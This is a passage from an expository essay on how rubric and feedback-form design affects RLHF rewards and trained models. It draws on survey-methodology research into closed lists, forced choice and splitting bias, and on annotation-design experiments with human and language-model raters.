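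Gunjal and colleagues also tried training without a formula. They gave a judge model the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", and had it produce one score from 1 to 10. This gave their best results overall, but nobody can tell from the score how much each criterion counted, as they could with a fixed sum.

The verifier's ticks can also be wrong. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge ticked the criterion anyway. Fan and Yoon then deleted the content that a criterion required from 1,000 answers that had earned credit, and had the judges score them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Judges like these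 might tick a criterion about leaving the decision to the user because of a stock phrase such as "it's up to you", even at the end of an answer that strongly urges the user to resign.

In *MetaRubric* the weights also change during training. After each stage, groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average gain weight and the others lose some, within limits meant to keep a "nice-to-have" criterion from outweighing a "must-have". This focuses training on the model's weakest areas, but a criterion can count for more in one stage than in the last even though nobody has judged it more important.

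### Splitting one consideration into several

The number of criteria can determine which answer wins even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose the menu for the job question lists completeness, brevity and leaving the decision to the user, all with equal weight. Answer A covers everything, but it is long and tells the user to resign. Answer B is brief and leaves the decision to the user, but omits some practical points. A meets one of the three criteria and B meets two, so B wins.

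Now the designer replaces completeness with separate items for savings, health insurance and job prospects. A meets all three and B meets none, so A now meets three of the five criteria and B meets two. This reverses the ranking, although neither answer has changed and no rater or verifier has changed a judgment about completeness, brevity or the user's right to decide.

| Scoring | Answer A | Answer B |
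|---|---|---|
| Three criteria, equal weights | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Completeness split into three, equal weights | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Completeness split into three, with one third of the total weight shared among its items | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Splitting one of n equally weighted criteria into k items raises its share of the score from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). In this example, splitting it into two items would produce a tie, and splitting it into three would reverse the result. Splitting may also influence what raters consider important, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

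The reversal carries over into training. Several of the rubric studies above use Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares the answers sampled for one prompt. The standard form subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. If the group contains only A and B, this division removes the effect of the gap's size, so a win by 3/5 to 2/5 counts as much as a win by 2/3 to 1/3. Training therefore pushes the model towards brief answers that leave the choice open before the split, and just as hard towards long answers that tell people what to do after it.

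*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about longer hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but it loses to a less informative answer that makes a recommendation, because three overlapping criteria all reward that recommendation.

Hand-set weights don't prevent this. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Two of its seven criteria concern the calculation. Three concern caution about the dose: recommending a partial correction, explaining the reason for it and mentioning the risk of correcting too fast. Each subject has one criterion labelled essential. But with the weights the researchers used in training, caution accounts for 49% of the total and calculation for 32%, because caution has more criteria. Doctors might well approve of that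 ratio, but the rubric contains no separate decision about it.

Rubric writers have good reason to split criteria, since a verifier can check "mentions health insurance" more reliably than "is complete". Yang, Zhang and colleagues require each criterion to test one thing, make sense on its own and not overlap with others, so that the same property doesn't earn credit repeatedly. Separate criteria for savings, health insurance and job prospects meet all these requirements, since an answer can mention any one of them without the others. The ban on overlap therefore removes duplicates but not the splitting effect, and requiring each criterion to test one thing encourages more splitting.

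### Restoring the original weights

The simplest remedy is to fix the weight of each consideration before dividing it into items. If completeness keeps one third of the total, each of its three items gets one ninth, and A and B return to 1/3 and 2/3. The finer items still help, because an answer that mentions only savings now earns 1/9 for it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes groups of criteria that earn credit only if an answer meets all of them. That would restore the same scores for A and B, but an answer covering two of the three practical points would get nothing for them.

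Either remedy requires someone to decide which criteria belong together. A designer could reasonably put savings and health insurance under finances, and job prospects under career. That would leave four considerations, each with a quarter of the weight, and A and B would tie.

Some developers prefer not to merge similar criteria. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), language models write criteria from the standpoint of different roles, and software deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one. The developers keep similar criteria on the grounds that agreement between roles may signal importance. This argument is good when the roles are independent. It is weaker when one model plays all of them, and it fails when a single author split a criterion to make it easier to check.

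*Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats repetition as a problem. Its method ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them. If it drops each criterion independently half the time, three copies of one requirement all disappear only one time in eight, so the method can also drop similar criteria as a block. Dropping them together changes how often completeness counts, but A still beats B by 3/5 to 2/5 whenever all five items remain.

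Other methods use the results to detect overlap. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives less weight to a criterion whose results rise and fall with those of others, then combines these weights with importance weights set in advance. But criteria can be correlated in a sample of answers without measuring the same thing. In the example, B meets both brevity and leaving the decision to the user, and A meets neither, so the two criteria have identical results. A method that gave half the weight to this pair and half to the completeness items would produce another tie.

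Correlated criteria can also be useful separately. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) analysed scores on five criteria for 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Two criteria had a correlation of 0.74, and the five probably measured only two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still added some information about which work to accept.

Yang, Pan and colleagues instead have a language model compare the importance of every pair of criteria in both orders. A criterion counts as more important only if the model picks it both times. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, and a standard matrix calculation finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. In the job example, this would help only if the model ranked "mentions health insurance" and the other fragments below brevity and leaving the decision to the user.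 With a multiple of three, the scores would return to 1/3 and 2/3. If the model considered all five items equally important, each would get one fifth of the weight and A would still score higher.

In their tests, this method chose the better of two answers modestly more often than equal weights did. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.5% on one benchmark and from 72.0% to 76.2% on another. The researchers chose the multiple separately for each benchmark, which may make the results look slightly better than they are, but every value of two or more that they tried still did better on average than the strongest rival. Training a small model with the new weights instead of equal ones also raised its win rate from 19.1% to 23.5% on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model picks the better of two answers. Both win rates are corrected for answer length.

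Gunjal and colleagues found no such benefit in their medical data. Their trained model scored 38.8% without importance labels in the rubrics and 37.2% with them. The labels may have been poor, since a language model assigned them in the same step as it wrote the criteria. Good medical answers may also tend to meet most of the criteria while bad ones miss most of them, in which case almost any weights would give the same ranking. Weights matter more when an answer can meet one criterion only at the expense of another, as often happens with completeness and brevity.

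## Does a fixed list change what people say matters?

Survey researchers studied this question long before people began rating chatbot answers. Their main tool is the *split-ballot experiment*, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of the same question, so a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the question and not from the people. These experiments, together with research on how people make decisions, show that a list can greatly change what people report by leaving considerations out or by dividing one consideration into several.

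The studies are about jobs, elections and cars rather than AI answers. Survey respondents also usually see a list once, while raters may use the same form for weeks. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to feedback tools, but raters probably respond to lists in similar ways.

### Open and closed questions

A closed question makes people choose from a list, while an open one lets them answer in their own words. In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared the two by asking people what they would most prefer in a job. Salganik gives both versions in *Wiki surveys*. The closed one offered a high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Nearly 60% of answers to the open one fell outside these five categories.

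The closed list leaves out friendly colleagues and a short commute, for example. A reader could still easily take it for complete, because it covers pay, security, free time, promotion and meaning.

A list can also make one answer far more common. Schuman and Presser asked people what is most important in preparing children for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list, 61.5% of people chose it. Without a list, only 4.6% gave an answer in this category.

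Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar experiment from after the 2008 US presidential election. Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to their choice. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58% picked it, but only 35% of those who answered without a list mentioned it. Voters also chose each of the other four issues at least slightly more often when it was listed.

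The economy gained 23 percentage points from being listed, and thinking for oneself gained 57. One likely reason for the difference is that the economy was in crisis in late 2008, so many voters would have thought of it anyway. If raters behave similarly, listing accuracy may change their judgments little, because few people need a reminder that an answer should be true. Listing "respect for the user's right to decide" could change them much more. The considerations designers are least likely to think of may therefore depend most on being listed.

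### What open questions miss

Open answers can distort people's views too. It is hard to believe that only 4.6% of people consider independent thinking very important for children. Someone who answers "a good education" may value independent thinking just as much but not think of it at that moment, or may consider it part of a good education. Researchers also have to sort open answers into categories, and another team might have put more of them under thinking for oneself.

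The wording of an open question can change the answers as much as a list can. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned about 900 American adults one of four open questions and recorded the first problem each person mentioned.

| Open question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
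| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world unless somebody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey of 1,005 people gave a similar result. The share who mentioned global warming or the environment was 2% with the first question and 21% with the last. The four questions differ in meaning, so it isn't a mistake to answer them differently. Answers to the first question are not a complete record of what people care about, but some observers had treated them as one when they concluded that the economy was Americans' top priority.

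A designer who replaces a fixed list with an open question still influences what raters consider through the question's wording. "What was wrong with this answer?" and "How might this answer affect the user a year from now?" both allow any reply, but only the second prompts raters to think about long-run effects, which fixed lists also tend to omit.

Open answers also depend on what people have recently heard about. Yeager and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of the economy may have helped make it such a common answer. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested experimentally whether open answers reflect people's important concerns or merely whatever is on their minds, and found that on balance they reflect important concerns. Another worry is that open questions measure how well people express themselves. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions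 Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered them, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer.

Other evidence is less favourable to open questions. *Can we trust measures of trust?* (2021) reviews studies in which people skipped open questions more often than closed ones. It also cites research in which the two formats led to different conclusions about drinking and about patients' satisfaction with their doctors. But open questions didn't always improve researchers' predictions, and sorting the answers introduced errors.

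Neither format is therefore a reliable standard for judging the other. The widespread use of closed questions doesn't show that they are more reliable, because Salganik and Geer both attribute that use to cost and convenience. Researchers can count ticks much more easily than they can classify sentences.

### When the distortion cancels out

A list can exaggerate how many people care about something and still measure change correctly. If listing the economy adds about 20 points to its share every year, a real increase of ten points will still appear as ten points. This is why Pew repeats the exact wording of earlier questions when it wants to measure a trend. Results for one wording can also be quite stable. Yeager and colleagues compared their first question with a CBS News and *New York Times* poll from the same month, and global warming or the environment got 1% in both.

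Schuman later warned against taking single percentages literally. The politics website Good Authority quotes his reminder that answers "are also shaped by the questions we ask". This is less of a problem for developers who use the same form to test two versions of a model, because they are comparing scores rather than interpreting one alone. If the second version scores higher on accuracy, raters probably do find it more accurate. But developers can't tell from the comparison whether a gain in accuracy was worth a loss in something the form omits.

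Comparisons between groups are riskier, because a question's format may affect one group more than another. Pew found that less educated respondents are more likely to agree with a statement when they can only agree or disagree. When Pew asked people to choose between two opposing statements instead, both the overall result and the differences between education groups changed considerably. A form that asks raters whether they agree that an answer is helpful could likewise exaggerate or hide disagreement between groups of raters.

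### How a list changes an answer

Memory explains some of the effect. People can recognise an important consideration that they wouldn't have thought of unprompted, and "to think for themselves" may be one. If so, the list has helped them report something they do value.

A list also restricts what people can report. Someone who mainly wants friendly colleagues can't say so when choosing from the list of five job preferences. They must choose their second preference or refuse to answer, and interviewers and software usually discourage refusal.

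People also look to a form for clues about what the researcher wants to know. When asked how successful they had been in life, 34% of people reported high success on a scale from −5 to 5, but only 13% did so on a scale from 0 to 10, probably because they took the negative numbers to mean failure and the low positive ones to mean modest success. Similarly, people may take a list as a guide to which answers are relevant. This effect could be stronger among paid raters, who often assume that whoever commissioned the task knows more than they do.

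Finally, a list lets people stop at the first acceptable answer they find, which psychologists call *satisficing*. A respondent who would have named friendly colleagues after some thought may see "high income", consider it good enough and move on. Pew notes that people filling in a form themselves tend to choose items near the top, while those who hear the options by telephone tend to choose later ones. Pew therefore shuffles many of its lists, which spreads the advantage of a good position evenly across the items but does not stop people from settling for an early one.

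Which explanation is right matters for a feedback form. Suppose a designer adds "leaves the decision to the user" and many raters mark it as important. If the item reminded them of something they value, the new data are better than the old. If they took it as a hint about what the company wants, the data mostly record the designer's opinion. We can't tell which happened from the difference between 61.5% and 4.6%, because either process could produce it.

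### Why an "other" box rarely helps

Respondents to the closed version of Pew's election question could name an issue that wasn't among the five listed, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those who answered the open version. Even with that option, answers outside the five were less than a fifth as common as they were without a list.

The order of questions is part of the reason. Pew has found that people who have just answered closed questions on a subject are much more likely to repeat ideas from them in an open answer, so it usually puts open questions about national problems near the start of a survey. An "other" box normally comes after the list, when the listed items are fresh in people's minds. The write-in criteria in OpenAI's *CoVal* project have the same problem.

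Comment boxes at the end of a survey get even less use. *What do web survey panel respondents answer when asked "Do you have any other comment?"* (2015) examined two Dutch web panels. Only 3.6% of respondents in the general panel and 5.7% in a panel of immigrants left a final comment. Some of these comments were complaints about unclear questions or the survey's length, which don't show what the questions left out. In PRISM, 22% of participants used the "Other" box when rating which qualities matter in an AI model. People may be more willing to write when the box belongs to a specific question, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

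*What else are you worried about?* (2017) found that people were more likely to answer an open question about their worries if they were more educated or were interviewed face to face. The researchers point out that someone completing a form alone might ignore a small text field at the bottom. This may partly explain why Geer found that few people skipped open questions while other researchers found that many did. On a feedback form, the "other" box would then mostly collect the concerns of raters who are comfortable writing, and an empty box would not show that a rater had nothing to add.

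Asking directly for an explanation works better than leaving a comment box at the end. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) describes Schuman's 1966 proposal to ask a random selection of respondents to explain their answers to a closed question. This costs less than asking everyone but still represents the whole sample.

In their own surveys, Singer and Couper asked people whether researchers could use data that a web survey records automatically, then asked why. They had explained that they never track browsing, but many people still wrote that they worried about someone tampering with their computer. A yes-or-no question alone would have recorded the refusals but not this fear.

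An overall score can sometimes capture concerns that a form doesn't list. Pew reports that people who have just rated their marriage sometimes leave it out when they rate their overall happiness, apparently to avoid repeating themselves. Raters who have already scored accuracy and completeness might similarly use the overall score for everything else. In *HelpSteer2*, however, helpfulness scores followed correctness scores so closely that raters don't seem to have done this much.

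### Ticking boxes or answering each item

People may give too little attention to a consideration even when it is on the list. Many forms let people tick whatever applies and leave the rest blank. The alternative, which survey researchers call *forced choice*, requires a yes or no for every item.

*Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons of the two formats, from two web surveys and one paper survey of Washington State University students. Each question had 9 to 15 options. Students ticked 4.1 options on average in the check-all format but said yes to 5.0 when they had to answer every item. The forced-choice average was higher in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15.

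The gap was small when students reported facts about themselves, such as which items on a list they owned (6.4 against 6.7). It was much larger when they chose phrases to describe the campus (4.4 against 6.6). Students also accepted more criteria for admitting applicants to the university, 6.1 instead of 5.0. The admissions question is the closest to a feedback form, because it asks what should count in a judgment. A student presumably knows whether they own a car but may have no opinion on an admission criterion until a question requires one.

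Smyth and colleagues attribute the difference to how carefully people read the list. In the web surveys, students spent on average two and a half times as long on forced-choice questions, which seems too long to be explained by the extra clicks alone. Among students who ticked boxes, those who took longer than average chose 5.6 options and the others 3.7. The faster students also favoured the first three options over the last three in eight of the ten questions presented in both orders, as satisficing would predict. The comparison of fast and slow students is less convincing than the comparison of randomly assigned formats, because ticking more boxes takes longer.

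Forced choice might instead have produced too many yeses, if undecided students said yes to be agreeable. The researchers tested this by adding a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two questions. The students who chose it would not otherwise have said yes, and on the question about sports teams, most would have said no. The researchers couldn't check the answers against independent records, so they did not claim that forced choice is more accurate. A 2019 Pew study found that it tends to be more accurate, especially on sensitive subjects, and Pew now generally avoids tick-all-that-apply questions.

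The size of the effect varies. Smyth and colleagues cite an earlier mail survey in which forced choice increased the number of marked options by 6% on one question and 61% on another. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, a review of such studies, points out that a difference in a large sample can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

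For feedback tools, what a blank checkbox means may matter more than the average number of ticks. Suppose the form for the question about leaving a stable job has a checkbox for "tells the user what to do". A blank could mean that the answer left the choice open, that the rater couldn't decide, or that the rater never read the item. If a developer treats every blank as "no", the reward model will learn to treat all three cases the same. Requiring a yes or no removes most of this ambiguity, but it slows raters down, so the same budget buys fewer ratings.

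### Noticing what is missing

Forced choice makes people consider every item on a list, but not items the list omits. Decision researchers have used *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, to measure how well people allow for such omissions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), used one to show why a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems.

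One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 hypothetical cases of a car failing to start belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that was missing three of its main branches. To account fully for the missing causes, the second group needed to put all of those cases under "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that amount. College students, who presumably knew less about cars, accounted for even less of what was missing.

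An example with invented numbers shows where the remaining cases go. Suppose mechanics with the full tree assign 40 of the 100 cases to the three branches that the other group won't see, and 6 to "all other problems". The second group should then put 46 cases under "all other problems", but suppose it puts only 26 there. The other 20 go to the three specific branches still on its tree, so those causes look more common than they would have on the full tree. Leaving causes off a list therefore hides them and also makes the remaining ones seem more important.

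The mechanics' estimates are stronger evidence against relying on "other" than a comment box that nobody fills in. A survey respondent may leave a box empty to save time, but the mechanics had to give a number for "all other problems" and didn't have to write anything. They still underestimated how much belonged there. One difference from rating AI answers is that the causes of car failures can be counted, but counting can't establish how much weight a user's right to decide deserves.

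*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by missing branches, but still didn't adjust enough for them. So experts reviewing a list in their own field would catch more omissions than other people but still miss some. Their knowledge also may not extend to everything the list should cover.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people adjust too little. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a listed branch (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Each explanation suggests a different improvement to a feedback form. Examples of unlisted concerns would help raters who can't think of any, and clearer definitions would help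 those who put a concern under the wrong heading. Raters who trust the form too much may only need to be told that the list is incomplete.

### Dividing one consideration into several

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. People assigned more failures to the two parts together than to the undivided branch, even though the causes were the same.

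A specific, vivid item can attract people who would pass over the broader category. In January 2002, Pew asked Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose it. If the war on terrorism were only one part of foreign policy, the broader option should have drawn at least as many people. The comparison isn't exact, because fighting terrorism also involved domestic measures.

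If a feedback form averages its items, splitting one consideration into several items can give it more weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, investigated whether people correct for the split when they set the weights themselves. Their participants worked with value trees, which divide a decision into broad objectives and each objective into more specific attributes. Every tree had the same three objectives, but the number of attributes varied from three to six.

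Perfectly consistent people would give an objective the same total weight however many parts it had. If completeness deserves 40% of a score, then its parts, savings, health insurance and job prospects, should together get 40%. Weber and colleagues found instead that people gave significantly more weight to the parts of a tree described in more detail. The researchers suggest that details make an objective easier to notice and recall.

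The researchers found the splitting effect with several ways of measuring weights. It was somewhat weaker when they inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole alternatives than when people weighted each attribute separately. Inferring weights on the job question would mean having raters compare whole answers, then working out from their judgments how much completeness mattered to them.

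Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a more precise explanation. They suppose that people begin by giving every item in a group the same weight and then adjust towards what they actually prefer. Because people tend to stop too early, their final weights are too close to equal. A simple formula captures the idea:

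weight given = a × equal share + (1 − a) × actual priority

Here *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the person sticks to equal weights. With *a* = 0 the person reports their priorities exactly, and with *a* = 1 they give every item the same weight.

Suppose a rater believes that, on the job question, completeness should count for 40% of the score, brevity for 20% and leaving the decision to the user for 40%. Suppose also that *a* is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. The table shows the weights this rater would give on different forms.

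| Form | Completeness | Brevity | Leaving the decision to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's actual priorities | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Three criteria | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Completeness divided into three, with all five items in one list | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| The three main criteria weighted first, then completeness divided | 36% | 28% | 36% |

Each item on the five-item list starts at 20%, so the three parts of completeness start at 60% in total. The rater lowers this to 52%, but not all the way back to 40%. Much of the extra weight comes from the criterion "leaving the decision to the user", which drops from 36% to 28% even though the rater's opinion of it hasn't changed. Weighting the main criteria first prevents this splitting effect, but the weights are still too close to equal, and brevity gets more than the rater thinks it deserves. A designer could exploit this by making a minor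 item a main criterion.

Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model with employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic effects of plans for expanding the electricity system. Each employee gave two sets of weights, one from a single list and one from a tree of grouped attributes. The differences between the sets were consistent with people starting from equal weights and adjusting too little. Jacobi and Hobbs then used the model to estimate the weights without this bias and examined how the correction affected the ranking of the plans. The employees knew the subject and were considering a realistic decision, so the problem isn't limited to students with no reason to care about the result.

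The evidence about individuals is less secure than it may appear. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) re-examined data from earlier experiments and argued that researchers can't infer an individual's bias from a group's average weights. Averages tend towards even weights whatever the individuals do. If three raters each give 80% to a different criterion and 10% to each of the other two, every criterion averages 33%, as if they had all weighted the criteria equally, though none came close to doing so.

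Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also showed that bias can come from how analysts calculate weights. Some analysts ask people only to rank the items and then convert the ranks into weights. One common rule for three items gives three points to the first, two to the second and one to the third. A rater who ranks leaving the decision to the user first, completeness second and brevity third would give completeness two of the six points, or 33%. If the designer divides completeness into three items, those items take second, third and fourth place. The rule now gives five points to the first item, four to the second and so on, so the three completeness items get nine of the fifteen points, or 60%, although the rater's priorities haven't changed.

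This criticism is a good reason to doubt that everyone who sees a divided criterion overvalues it. It is less reassuring for developers who average many people's weights, because the distorted average enters their training data whichever raters caused it. The source of the distortion does matter when developers try to correct it. Jacobi and Hobbs had two sets of weights from each person, so they could compare each person's two sets. A developer who has only group averages can't tell raters who overweighted the divided criterion from raters who actually value it highly, and a uniform correction would make the second group's weights less accurate.

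## Does the design of an annotation screen change the trained model?

A form that changes raters' answers may not change the model trained on them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They had people label the same tweets on five differently designed screens, trained separate models on each set of labels and compared the models' predictions. They use *annotation sensitivity* to mean the influence of the collection method on the labels and on the models trained on them.

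Earlier work had shown that screen design affects labels. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), Beck, Eckman, Chew and Kreuter, who all later worked on the five-screen experiment, had people mark tweets for hate speech and offensive language. People marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

### Five screens, two labels

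Kern and colleagues chose 3,000 English tweets from an older collection, including some that earlier annotators had agreed on and some they had disagreed on. They recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each person to one design. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Three people labelled each tweet in each design.

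| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

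The single screen gave the lowest rates for both labels. This fits the surveys by Smyth and colleagues, in which students ticked fewer options on a list than they accepted when they had to answer every item. Some annotators may have picked one label and moved on. Seeing both labels together may also have led them to distinguish more sharply between the two. But the direction of the effect varies. In the 2022 study, people marked more tweets as offensive on one screen (40.0%) than on two (33.8% or 35.4%, depending on the order).

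Going through all the tweets twice may have tired the annotators. In the two designs that required this, they applied each label less often when it came in the second round. Kern and colleagues suspect boredom but did not test for it.

The researchers then trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to predict the labels. They used 2,250 of the tweets for training and the other 750 for testing. They kept the settings the same for every design and repeated each training run ten times.

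The layout of the annotation screen affected what the models learned to classify as offensive language. Models trained on labels from the four split designs agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.861 to 0.901 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their agreement with models trained on labels from the single screen was lower, at 0.679 to 0.754.

The hate speech result is harder to interpret. Agreement ranged from 0.751 to 0.839, and the single-screen models didn't stand out. Different people worked on each design, and even two groups using identical screens would have produced somewhat different labels and models. Without a second group on the same screen, there is no way to tell how much of the disagreement came from the design.

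The models differed less in accuracy than in which tweets they flagged. On test labels pooled from all five designs, balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from their own design than on those from other designs. The single-screen models were the worst at predicting offensive language on every test set, including their own. The single-screen labels may have been noisier, rather than reflecting a different but consistent idea of what is offensive.

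### Why no design counts as correct

People marked about seven percentage points more tweets as offensive on most of the split designs than on the single screen. The extra tweets could be offensive ones that people overlooked on the single screen, or harmless ones that they marked because a separate question made them look for offence. The accuracy scores can't show which, because the test labels came from the same five screens. Kern and colleagues also saw no reason to treat the labels in the older collection as more correct than their own, and concluded that none of their designs was clearly better than the others.

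A researcher can't show that one design is correct, because there is no independent record of whether a tweet is offensive to check the labels against. If each tweet has one true label, differences between the designs' labels are errors, but if the labels are equally valid, the researcher's choice of screen changes the concept the model learns.

Consistency is a partial substitute. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people with a real preference should give the same answer when a question is repeated, reworded without changing its meaning or asked in a different order. Many ratings may fail this test because people make up a view on the spot or have none. In their analysis of two feedback datasets, one of them PRISM, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

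People can be consistently wrong about what a question means. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass every consistency check. Neither consistency nor agreement between raters can reveal that a consideration was left out.

### When the rater is a language model

Language models now do much of the rating, so it matters whether design affects them less than it affects people. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They asked for the two labels separately or together, in either order, with tweets shown singly or in batches of six, and with or without a confidence score. Combining these choices gave twelve designs, all with the same definitions, and each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

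Median agreement (kappa) between repeated runs of the same model and design was 0.91. It fell to 0.76 when the same model labelled the tweets under another design. A developer who checks an AI judge by running it twice under the same design could therefore miss the effect of design.

On average, presenting tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. The effects varied widely between models. Batching raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

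Reiter and colleagues use the term *instrument uncertainty* for variation from the choice of design and model. They compared it with sampling error, which arises because a study covers only some tweets. The table shows how the 95% margin of error grows as each source of variation is added.

| Sources of variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
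| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Also task design | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

The total variance is 76.7 times the variance from sampling error alone for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech. Labelling more tweets would reduce only the sampling error, which is already small.

By the same kind of measure, people were less sensitive to design than models. Across the five human designs, the standard deviation of the rates was 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Across the six model designs without confidence scores, it was 4.6 and 5.1, or 1.4 and 1.9 times as large. But the two sets of designs weren't identical, and each human rate averages about 180 people, which hides any one person's unusual reaction to a screen, while the figure for models includes each model's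 own reactions. A single model may therefore be no more sensitive than a single person, but a developer who uses one model as the judge doesn't benefit from averaging.

We also can't predict how a design will affect a model by testing it on people. Presenting the hate speech and offensive language labels together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by about six points, but raised the models' rate by 2.7 points when offensive language came first and by 1.1 points when hate speech came first.

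Reiter and colleagues did not train any model on these labels. Their results show that design affects AI raters, but not how much it would change a model trained on the ratings.

### Ratings or rankings

A shift in the overall rate matters when a developer trains a classifier. It may matter less for an assistant, because training often only compares answers to the same prompt. The greater risk is a design that changes which of those answers annotators rate higher.

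Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two common feedback formats in *Peering Through Preferences*. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, either scored single answers from 1 to 7 or chose the better of two. The instructions for both formats named accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, but the scores and choices disagreed in nearly 60% of comparisons for both people and the model.

That figure overstates the conflict because it includes every case where one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In 500 comparisons by people, the two formats produced opposite winners 14.2% of the time, which is still about a third of the cases where both produced a winner. Some of these reversals probably reflect ordinary disagreement between people, since even within the ranking format, one person's choice matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time.

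The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. Each selected the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and people judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 45.1% with the reward model trained on choices, but only to 39.2% with the one trained on scores. When people scored each answer instead, the reward model trained on scores did slightly better, with a gain of 5.0 points compared with 4.3. Which reward model did better therefore depended on whether people evaluated the answers by choosing or by scoring. Kern and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their test labels.

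A test with known answers avoids this difficulty. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), a language model judging deliberately misleading examples scored 52.35 when it assessed answers singly and 36.05 when it compared them in pairs. This is a reason for caution about comparisons by AI judges, but it doesn't show that people make the same mistakes. Developers still commonly train on rankings, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

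### Changing the criteria themselves

The experiments so far changed how raters gave a judgment but not which considerations they were shown. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, came closer to testing the list of criteria itself. They had a language model score answers under six sets of instructions and trained an assistant on 30,000 pairs of answers from each. They averaged each assistant's results on tests of chat, coding, mathematics and reasoning.

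| Instructions to the AI rater | Average test score |
|---|---|
| No training on ratings | 34.03 |
| Score one answer, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Score two answers, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Score two answers, general guidelines | 41.30 |
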